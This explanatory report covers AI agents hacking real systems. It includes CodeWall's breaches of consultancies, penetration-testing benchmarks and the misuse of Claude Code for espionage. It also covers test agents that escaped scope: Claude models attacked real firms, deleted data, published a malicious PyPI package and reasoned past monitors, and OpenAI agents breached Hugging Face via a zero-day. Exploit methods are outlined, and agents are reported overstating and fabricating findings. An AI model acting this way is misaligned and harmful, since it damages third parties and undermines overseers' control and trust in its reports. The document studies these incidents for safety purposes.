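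| Data claimed | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 accounts | 3.17 trillion rows (131.2 terabytes) | 159 billion transaction rows, 9,989 AI conversations, 36,869 tokens |
| Time to entry | Under 2 hours, to full database access | Same day, exact time not given | 18 minutes, to the first login |
| First report to fix | 1 day | 2 days | 2 days (password changed after 1) |
| Company's position | No evidence of access to client data | Isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data | Disputes CodeWall's description and the scale |

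The entry times aren't comparable because the two hours at McKinsey cover the whole attack chain, while the eighteen minutes for Pyxis cover only getting in as an ordinary user. CodeWall doesn't say how much longer the agent took to reach the databases there. The repair times start from CodeWall's first email, although the flaws were open before that. At Bain, CodeWall waited five days between finding the problems and reporting them, and doesn't explain why.

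All three companies fixed something, which is the best outside evidence that the flaws existed. The details come only from CodeWall, and its account is not always consistent. CodeWall says in its Bain post that the agent learns from every engagement and had learned what to look for from McKinsey and BCG by the time it reached Bain. But CodeWall's own timelines show the BCG and Bain tests starting on the same day, which left the agent little time to learn from BCG.

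CodeWall calls the series "Three for Three" but doesn't say how many other companies its agent has tested. Its posts show that the consultancies had protected most of what they put online. The agent found login pages nearly everywhere at BCG, and CodeWall says most of Bain's public systems were locked down. But an agent that can check hundreds of endpoints can expose a lot of data by finding just one that somebody forgot to protect, provided that endpoint uses a powerful account.

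### How much a row count says about harm

The BCG exposure contained about 20 times as many rows as Bain's and tens of thousands of times as many as McKinsey's, but it may well have been the least harmful of the three.

The contents of most of the 3.17 trillion rows are unknown, because the collections for which CodeWall gives row counts total only about 236 billion, or 7%. Of those, 201 billion are workforce data that CodeWall describes as "aggregated", so many may describe groups of employees rather than individuals. The pay benchmarks are medians for a job title at a company. Several rows can also describe the same person. There are more records of employees' skills than there are people on Earth, and the records of joiners and leavers are monthly snapshots that can include the same person repeatedly.

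The rows must also be short. Dividing 131.2 terabytes by 3.17 trillion rows gives about 41 bytes per row, enough for around 41 characters of plain text. Data warehouses compress what they store, so the uncompressed rows may be several times longer, but a typical row probably holds a few codes and numbers rather than a full document such as a CV.

The total is also weak evidence of what the agent read. Databases generally record each table's row count and size. BCG's figures almost certainly come from this metadata, since CodeWall gives both a row count and a storage size. Kiledjian suggested that McKinsey's figures might come from metadata too. Copying BCG's 131.2 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 12 days, but BCG closed the endpoint two days after the agent found it.

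Anyone willing to pay could presumably have licensed much of the data in BCG's warehouse from the same vendors. If someone copied the data, it would hurt the vendors' business and might put BCG in breach of its licences. It could also hurt the people whose job histories and pay were included, though vendors were already selling that information. The list of 399 BCG employees and their client cases was not for sale, and although it takes up almost none of the warehouse, it could tell a competitor which companies were hiring BCG and perhaps why.

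The same goes for Bain. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name, is safer than data with names, but it isn't anonymous. One code links all of a person's purchases, and Bain's rows also included postcodes and income bands. Someone who knew a few of a neighbour's purchases might be able to find the matching code and read the rest. That would take effort for each person, though, and would mostly reveal their shopping.

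The chatbot conversations can be understood without that kind of analysis. In one that CodeWall quotes, a client's employee asks how many customers one company lost to another. Such a question can reveal what a company is worried about or planning, and the client presumably expected Bain to keep it private. The 9,989 conversations could therefore matter more than the 159 billion transactions. The tokens could matter more than either if they still worked, because they gave access to whatever the employees could see. The weights in the blast-radius formula should therefore reflect sensitivity. Row counts are popular because a database produces them automatically, whereas somebody has to judge how sensitive the data is.

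For comparison, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that attackers working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got into the administrator pages of 429 WordPress websites and stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. BCG's headline figure is about five million times larger, but no one has shown that anybody besides CodeWall accessed BCG's data warehouse.

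### Reco's tests of Salesforce sites

Reco, a company that sells security for online business software, has published similar tests with much smaller numbers. Many companies keep customer records in Salesforce and use it to build public websites, such as support forums, that draw on the same data. *Hacking Salesforce Sites With an LLM Agent* (Bachrach, 2026) describes an agent that starts from the address of such a site, maps what a visitor without a login can reach, tests it and writes its own programs to exploit what it finds. Reco chose companies whose disclosure policies allowed testing, and prohibited the agent from changing or deleting anything or extracting data in bulk.

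One target, a large technology company that Bachrach calls Helios, had a blog on its support site. A small piece of code looked up each post's view and like counts. The programmer had joined the post's identifier to the text of the query, the same mistake as in the toy shop's search. The agent recognised the mistake from an error message.

Salesforce's query language is more restrictive than ordinary SQL, so the agent couldn't query another table directly. Instead, it used blind injection to ask yes-or-no questions about the data. The page showed the post's real view count if the answer was yes and zero if it was no. From these answers, the agent spelled out the names and email addresses of 13 employees who had written posts, one character at a time. It also obtained personal phone numbers for three of them and followed links in the data to three customers' records.

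The code needed only view counts, but it could also reach employee and customer data because it used a setting called "without sharing", which makes Salesforce code ignore the rules on who may see which records. Bachrach thinks many developers use this setting because it means "everything just works", and OWASP says something similar about administrator rights. Helios made two separate mistakes, since a parameterised query would have kept the agent out and a stricter setting should have limited what it found once inside.

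On the same site, the agent read through files that anyone could download and found a log that a customer had attached to a support request. It recorded the customer's own logins, including session identifiers and parts of access tokens. Bachrach doesn't report that the agent tried to use them, and partial tokens may have been useless. But as at Bain, outsiders could read a log containing material from a login system.

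At a second company, which Bachrach calls Aegis Security, the agent didn't need injection because the site returned a person's name, phone number, job title and employer's billing address to anyone who supplied that person's email address. The number of records an attacker could get depended on how many addresses they knew, so the agent looked up employees on LinkedIn and other public sites, guessed their work addresses and tried them. Bachrach says this produced "a long list" of employees and partners but gives no count in the post. Collecting such a list seems hard to reconcile with the rule against bulk extraction.

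Bachrach's figure of 13 employees counts people whose details the agent read, while CodeWall's figure of trillions counts rows that it could have read. Helios may have had many thousands of reachable records, but Reco didn't estimate the total. Reco also has a product to sell, and because it doesn't name the companies, they can't confirm or dispute its claims. Its results still support the basic mechanism, since a second firm, working on different software, found a minor feature with access to far more data than it needed.

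## How well agents find and chain flaws in controlled tests

CodeWall published three successes but hasn't said how many of its attempts failed. Researchers who build their own vulnerable targets can count both successes and failures. In 2026, the best agents in such tests broke into 30% to 91% of larger sets of targets, depending on the model, its tools and how much the researchers told it in advance.

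### The odds of a five-step chain

Suppose an attack on the toy shop takes five steps. The agent has to find a forgotten endpoint, get past its login, inject a command, find a password in the results and use it on another system. If each step has a 50% chance of working and one failure ends the attack, the chain succeeds about 3% of the time.

Now suppose the agent can try each step up to four times. It fails a step only if all four tries fail, which happens about 6% of the time, and the odds for the whole chain change completely:

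```
One try per step:          0.5^5           = 0.03
Up to four tries per step: (1 - 0.5^4)^5   = 0.72
```

An agent given four attempts at the whole chain, starting over each time, would succeed only 12% of the time. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping progress between attempts.

Running an agent on these tests is cheap. Deng and colleagues report that their agent's attempts at a web challenge had a median cost of $0.18 and took about three minutes. An attempt on a simulated company network of five machines cost $28.50 and took about three hours.

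The 72% figure holds only if the agent can tell whether a step worked and remembers what it gained, and if nobody stops it. The tries must also be independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the next try's chance of success. They often aren't, because an agent that doesn't recognise a flaw the first time may well miss it the fourth time too.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran agents on 30 web challenges, three times each. Their simplest agent, which used GPT-5, succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs. It solved 12 challenges every time and seven once or twice, and it never solved the other 11. If every run had had an even chance of success, the agent would have solved about 26 challenges at least once, rather than 19.

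Two other experiments followed the same pattern. *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent five tries at each of 40 flaws. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave several systems three tries at each of 20 flaws, and PentestAgent did best. The "expected" column below assumes that tries are independent and targets are equally hard.

| Agent | Success per run | Tries | Expected to succeed at least once | Actual |
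|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest GPT-5 agent, 30 challenges | 50% | 3 | 88% | 63% |
| PenForge, 40 flaws | 20.5% | 5 | 68% | 30% |
| PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, 20 flaws | 31.7% | 3 | 68% | 50% |

Retrying helped every time, but much less than the simple calculation predicts. Some targets were too hard for the agent. In 36% of the failed runs in *From Assistant to Agent*, the agent also repeated an approach that had already failed in another run on the same target. These runs shared no memory. An operator could probably make the tries less alike by passing on notes from a failed run or switching to a different model.

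An attacker who doesn't care which company gets breached can also spread attempts across many companies. Even at a 3% success rate per chain, 100 similar targets would yield about three successes.

### Where long chains break

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems. In 42% of them, the agent had a workable idea but lacked a tool or some technical detail, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot a password it had found earlier, stuck with one approach for too long, or kept exploring and never attacked. Better tooling would have fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that take one to three steps, but only 21% of those on the simulated company network, where attacks take five to ten steps.

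PentestGPT, an older system, got stuck on a practice machine called Falafel. It used SQL injection to extract scrambled passwords from the database, then tried 47 times to unscramble them without switching to another route. Deng and colleagues built a successor, PentestGPT v2, which keeps estimating how promising each route is and drops those that keep failing. On Falafel, it stopped trying to unscramble the passwords, found a weakness in how the login page compared them, and went through two more users' accounts to gain full control of the machine.

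The new system also stores passwords and other discoveries outside the model's working text, so they aren't lost during a long session. On the company network, with GPT-5.2, better tools alone left the agent at two of the five machines. Better planning brought it to three, and the separate memory brought it to four.

Reusing a discovered password is one of the simplest ways to chain flaws. Erdem (2026) measured how often agents do it in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, running four older models 100 times each against one server with a vulnerable web shop, a remote login with a weak password, and an open file store containing credentials. Qwen2.5-coder tried the stored credentials on the remote login in 57% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never tried them.

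The zeros for Claude and Gemini may reflect the order in which they attacked the services rather than an inability to chain flaws. Both began with the web shop, and Erdem's instructions put the remote login before the file store, so they may have guessed the weak password before they saw the file. Erdem points out that both could see only about the last five exchanges, but GPT-4o-mini had the same limit, so this may matter less than the order. Gemini got into all three services in 85 runs and Claude in 61. An outage at Anthropic cut Claude's other 39 runs short.

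Newer systems seem to get stuck less often. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues report in *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) that an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three of their public practice targets. An older system, running Kimi K2.5 with human help, never finished two of them. In the stalled runs the researchers could review, it had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a plan of attack. Three targets is a small sample, and the two systems differed in both the model and the software around it.

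### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that agents built on GPT-4 had exploited 11 of 15 flaws on test websites. Erdem cites another of their results, that GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had their descriptions and only 7% without them. In later experiments, researchers have therefore paid close attention to what the agent knows at the start.

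Huang and colleagues tested their system, PenForge, on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real web application flaws, all rated critical. PenForge used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. It was given the target's address and a list of eight possible kinds of attack, but not the application's name or the location of the flaw. It first mapped the site's endpoints and ranked the likely attacks. It then created a specialist agent for the most promising attack and, if that failed, another for the next. PenForge exploited 12 of the 40 flaws within five tries, compared with 4 for the best earlier system.

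*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' ability to find flaws separately from their ability to exploit them. The researchers built 70 vulnerable web systems and ran two agents on all 70 and five agents on a subset of 50. Each agent first had to name the flaw. If it was wrong, the researchers told it the answer and let it continue. In 51 cases on the subset, an agent missed the flaw but exploited it once it knew what to look for. An ordinary test would have counted these cases as failures.

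The paper's main finding, that agents could exploit up to 90% of the flaws but find only about half, compares an agent that had a library of proven exploit templates with agents that did not. Without the library, that agent found 54% of the flaws and exploited 66%. With it, both rates rose to 90%. For the other four agents, the two rates were almost equal without the library. So prior knowledge of the flaws seems to matter more than the difference between finding and exploiting.

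Bouchari and colleagues studied which kinds of flaw agents failed to exploit. All their GPT-5 agents, as well as Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, solved 19 of the 30 challenges, and they tended to fail on the same kinds. The agents could not solve the challenges that required running code in a visitor's browser because they had no browser.

The agents had more trouble with business-logic flaws, in which every piece of code works as written but the application allows something its owner never intended. For example, a customer in the toy shop might be able to apply the same discount code ten times. The agents kept looking for injection flaws and bad settings, and didn't work out how the application was supposed to behave.

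The agents failed at blind SQL injection because the long exchange of questions and answers filled the model's context window. This finding comes from a single challenge and probably reflects a limit of those agents' design. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) gave an agent built-in procedures for each kind of flaw and report 66.7% success on blind SQL injection, twice the rate of a more general system. The percentages suggest very few challenges, perhaps only three. Across the full set of 104 challenges, the general system solved 80 and the AWE agent solved 54. Reco's agent had already used blind injection on a real company's site.

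*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested 19 models on 300 servers, the most targets of any of these tests. The agent received only the server's address and had to gain a command line on it within about 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each server ran one vulnerable program alongside either one or three secure ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, succeeding 69.3% of the time on servers with one secure program and 68.7% on those with three. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, did worst, with 12.0% and 10.7%.

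The 300 servers contained only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers. A server counted as broken into if any of three tries worked. The agents had Metasploit, a widely used toolkit with ready-made exploits. Gemini exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit had an exploit for it. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can recognise an outdated program and choose the right tool. This skill is still useful to attackers, since many real servers run outdated programs.

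| Test | Published | Model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PenForge, 40 critical web flaws | April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% in five tries |
| 30 web challenges | 2026 | GPT-5; Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% |
| 104 web challenges | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% in three tries |
| Simulated company network | 2026 | GPT-5.2; Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 of 5 machines |
| 50 known web flaws | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 66% exploited once told the flaw; 90% with templates too |
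| 300 servers, 30 known flaws | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.3% in three tries |
| Three practice targets | September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 known web flaws | November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 50% in three tries |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% with PentestGPT v2 on a collection of 104 challenges, but 63% with Claude Code on the 30 that Bouchari and colleagues took from the same collection. The scores reflect the tools and the choice of targets as well as the model. Claude Code had only one try at each challenge and no browser, and the researchers had picked the 30 to cover many kinds of flaw.

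Most of these models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026. Luo and colleagues found that a model's success correlated strongly with its score on a general test of ability (0.89 on the simpler servers).

### False findings

Agents also report break-ins that never happened. *From Assistant to Agent*, published in November 2026, tested three systems in 360 runs, telling them which known flaw each target had and what to retrieve, such as the contents of a particular file. The systems reported 132 successes, but a review of the full record of every run found that only 69 were real.

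Sometimes the agent guessed the answer or found it without exploiting the flaw. In other runs it misread the evidence. One system sent an attack, received an ordinary server error, and carried on as though it controlled the machine. In a chain, this kind of mistake also prevents retries, because an agent that believes a step worked won't try it again.

A newer model doesn't reliably fix this. When Yu and colleagues moved PentestGPT from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1, the share of failed runs with such misjudgements fell from 32% to 7%, but in another system, EnIGMA, it rose from 81% to 90%. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate check that looks for hard evidence in the raw output, such as the contents of the requested file.

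In a capture-the-flag exercise, retrieving the flag confirms the agent's finding. A real company's database contains no flag, so a person has to confirm each finding. This matters for CodeWall's post about McKinsey, because a language model wrote most of it from the agent's findings.

### What the test targets leave out

None of the targets in the table had people defending them. Luo and colleagues rebuilt the server after every try, so a failed attack had no consequences. On a real system, a failed attack might lock an account, crash the service or alert someone, which would hurt an attacker who relies on retries. If every try in the five-step chain had a 10% chance of alerting a defender who shut the agent out, the 72% chance of success would fall to about 30%.

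Defenders can also set up decoys. Deng and colleagues warn that their agent can't tell a convincing decoy from a real vulnerable service. But in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing attack agents, some agents altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences. Agents in the same tests also moved through company-like internal networks and found flaws that weren't part of the benchmark.

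In controlled tests, the agent also knows which machine to attack and, in most cases, that it has a flaw. An agent that starts from a company's name has to work out which of thousands of addresses belong to that company and which it may test. Researchers can also unintentionally build tests that suit their own system. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that some systems score above 70% on purpose-built tests and below 30% on shared ones.

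The scores also don't measure how much data an agent could reach. On CVE-Bench, an agent can succeed by crashing a website or logging in as its administrator. Luo and colleagues stopped each run once the agent had a command line, before it could look for data or move to another machine. Test servers hold no customer data.

Test scores can overstate or understate the risk of a large data exposure. An agent that exploits 70% of test flaws might find nothing of value behind them, while an agent with a mediocre score could have found the open endpoint at BCG, which led to the largest exposure CodeWall reported.

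### The 2025 espionage campaign

Some attackers already use agents in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

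The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own, and used mostly ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main decisions: whether to exploit a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

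In one example, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours. It logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the tables, extracted scrambled passwords, created an account for getting back in, and downloaded the results. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the work. Unlike in CodeWall's accounts, the agent copied data. Anthropic doesn't say how many records the group took from any victim.

Anthropic says Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false successes in *From Assistant to Agent* suggest that this is a general weakness of such agents.

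Outside researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. In a November 2025 article by the technology news site Ars Technica, security specialists questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than legitimate testers, who were reporting modest gains. Outsiders can check little of the report, because it names no victims, lists no technical traces that other defenders could search for, and doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at 80–90%. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. It also had a commercial interest, since the report recommends AI for defence.

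The 2026 tests weakened doubts about whether agents are capable of such attacks. The agents found services, exploited flaws and reused passwords with no human help, at least on undefended targets. The CyberXero thefts in Ukraine are further evidence that criminals can use agents to take data. Doubts about the evidence from the 2025 operation remain, because Anthropic's estimate is still the only source for how much of it Claude carried out alone.

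## Test agents that entered real organisations' systems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that should have involved only fictional organisations. Nobody had planned these break-ins or was using them to advertise a product. Anthropic had transcripts of each agent's actions, so it could work out what the agents had copied. Outsiders can't do this for CodeWall's tests.

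The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Their instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. When a model couldn't get the flag from its intended target, it looked elsewhere and found real companies' systems.

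Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints that didn't require a login. The organisations had not noticed, so a company's statement that it has found no evidence of an intrusion doesn't rule one out.

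Anthropic found some runs that its review had missed when it was collecting transcripts in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four incidents. Each run involved a single agent and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

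| Version of Claude | What it reached | Did its reasoning recognise a real target? | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company's web application with 433 users | Yes | The site stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A public software registry, then a security company's database | Briefly, then it dismissed the idea | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | One company's application | Only late in the run | The model stopped |
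| Early version of Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation's machine | It barely raised the possibility | The token budget ran out |

### Opus 4.7 and a company with a similar name

In the exercise, Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. The model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company, and found a real company with almost the same name.

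Within 45 actions of finding the real company's site, the model had downloaded every user's email address. It then read user data, found secrets, deleted a user's account and retrieved users' chat histories. Three other runs of the exercise attacked the same company. The model also found accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

The July post reported only that the runs extracted credentials and "obtained access to" a database with several hundred rows of production data, without specifying whether the model read the rows. According to the September assessment, the model copied user data in bulk and destroyed some of it. Both accounts probably describe a database of the same size, since 433 users would fit "several hundred rows". That is far fewer than BCG's 3.17 trillion rows, but CodeWall has never reported copying a whole user list or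 deleting anything.

Opus 4.7 stated in its reasoning that the site and its users were real. When Anthropic replayed the attack and paused it to ask questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It reasoned that it had permission because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

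### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It found a document with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. If the model published one, the company's machines would install it and run whatever code it contained.

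The model needed an account to publish the package on PyPI, and an email address to open the account. It spent most of the run trying to get one, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package stayed on PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked working credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database. Anthropic doesn't say what the model read there. The scanner was meant to run code from strangers, so it should never have held credentials for anything valuable.

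Early in the run, the model correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

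### The research model that stopped

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real. After about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets in search of the flag. One company had left a debug page open to the public. Such a page shows programmers an application's settings and errors, and this one displayed credentials. The model compromised the application with techniques that included reading those credentials and SQL injection. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. (Anthropic first wrote that the model had got into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one.)

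Later in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, labelled the company out of scope and stopped attacking. In July, Anthropic cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism", because the newest of the three models had behaved best.

The September assessment weakened that argument. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point where the model recognised the company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions brought a new 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tends to repeat the same decision, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

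The model was much more likely to quit when its instructions allowed it. Anthropic added a note saying the model could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay with that note, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### Opus 4.6 and the exercise it couldn't quit

The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to quit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer solve the exercise and ran a command to end the exercise, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

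In the meantime, the model explored and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A file on the machine contained a password that gave the model administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's personal information.

The model's reasoning almost always treated these machines as part of the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that they might belong to someone outside it. Anthropic finds this incident the least worrying of the four, largely because the model kept trying to stop. Anthropic has also studied this incident the least, because it found it last and the model is old.

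### From "operational failure" to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). There was a reasonable case for this, since the models had been given false information about their situation. Security exercises often include realistic-looking companies, so a convincing target could still have been part of the exercise. All the models were also carrying out their assigned task, which was to break into something.

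This interpretation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

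In one test for bias, Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, such as a web page or a server's response, and showed it on its own to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the incident. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the system was real.

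Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its operator should give that statement some weight, but Mythos 5 should have stopped believing it at some point as contrary evidence accumulated. It never ran systematic checks, even while it was looking for money to pay for a phone number.

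### Replaying the incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have stopped the models. Researchers take the transcript up to a chosen moment, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then behaves differently, the change probably matters to its decision.

For Opus 4.7, they replayed the moment at which it found the real company:

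| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour substantially, and most of its remaining activity after the notice was only reading. More evidence that the company was real had no effect, which makes sense because the model had already identified the company as real. A clear statement of scope in the original instructions might well have prevented this incident.

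Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its package plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

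Reminding the model of the rules became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. A single warning at the start of a run of a thousand actions may therefore do little, although Anthropic didn't test that directly.

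Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. At some points where Mythos 5 wrote that the environment was simulated, the tools' output suggested it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

A weakness of resampling is that each replay begins with a long record of the model misbehaving, which may lead it to continue. Some replays also used another copy of Claude to invent the responses of outside systems, and language models did most of the grading.

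### A simulated version of the exercise

Anthropic built new exercises that the model could solve only by leaving the systems it was permitted to use and going onto an imitation of the internet. It counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

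The newer models look much better only when compared with Mythos 5. The released versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% on the same test, slightly lower than the newer models, although both lines had been involved in real incidents. Sonnet 5 scored 12%. Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad, and the scores show little sign of steady improvement across models.

The percentages also don't predict how often a model would attack a real company. An automated examiner was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they also correctly stated in their reasoning that the environment was fake. Attacking a simulation does no harm, but a model can mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did during its own incident. No simulation can fully show how the newer models would behave if they made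 the same mistake.

Anthropic found no single cause in how it had trained Mythos 5, only one likely contributor. It had trained two versions of the model, and only one had practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, with a reward for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more useful. The company now says leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake.

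An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a language model that looks for sabotage and recklessness. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Nearly all these findings come from Anthropic's own staff and tools, and the company has a strong interest in its newer models looking safe. It has admitted a good deal that it could have left out, but outsiders can fully check only the Mythos 5 transcript, which it released. METR will investigate all four incidents under an agreement that runs for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

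The July explanation also does not easily account for a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Anthropic had begun its review because of a larger incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's production infrastructure and had spread over a weekend to several internal clusters, which are groups of servers that work together. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were and reported the attack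 to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym and other evaluations when they inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help them solve the exercises. They reached the internet through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in a product that OpenAI used in its test environment.

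On 10 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The accounts had write access to the platform. The credentials were publicly exposed, as Bain's password had been in public JavaScript.

An agent next exploited the way Hugging Face's servers process datasets, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. On 11 July, it published a dataset that made one of these servers return files from the server's own disk as though they were rows of data. The files included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

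The toy shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it lets suppliers upload price lists, and a list may refer to a second file containing the prices. If the shop's server opens whatever file the list refers to, a supplier can enter the name of the file that holds the server's passwords, and the shop will display them as prices. The programmer should allow references only to files within the upload. Running the program that opens uploaded files under an account with no valuable credentials also helps.

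The agents first read files, then used template injection to run commands. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, such as "Dear [name]", and many template systems also accept small pieces of code in the gaps. If an outsider can write the template, their code may run on the server. As in SQL injection, text from a user becomes part of a program. At Hugging Face, that text was in a dataset's configuration.

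| Step | What it gave the agents | How familiar the weakness was |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software in OpenAI's test environment | Access to the internet | Previously unknown |
| User credentials in a public dataset | Permission to write to Hugging Face | Ordinary |
| Dataset that returned the server's own files | Production credentials | Apparently a new flaw of an old type |
| Template injection in a dataset's configuration | Commands on Hugging Face's servers | Apparently a new flaw of an old type |
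| Cloud and cluster credentials within reach of those servers | Spread to other clusters | Ordinary |

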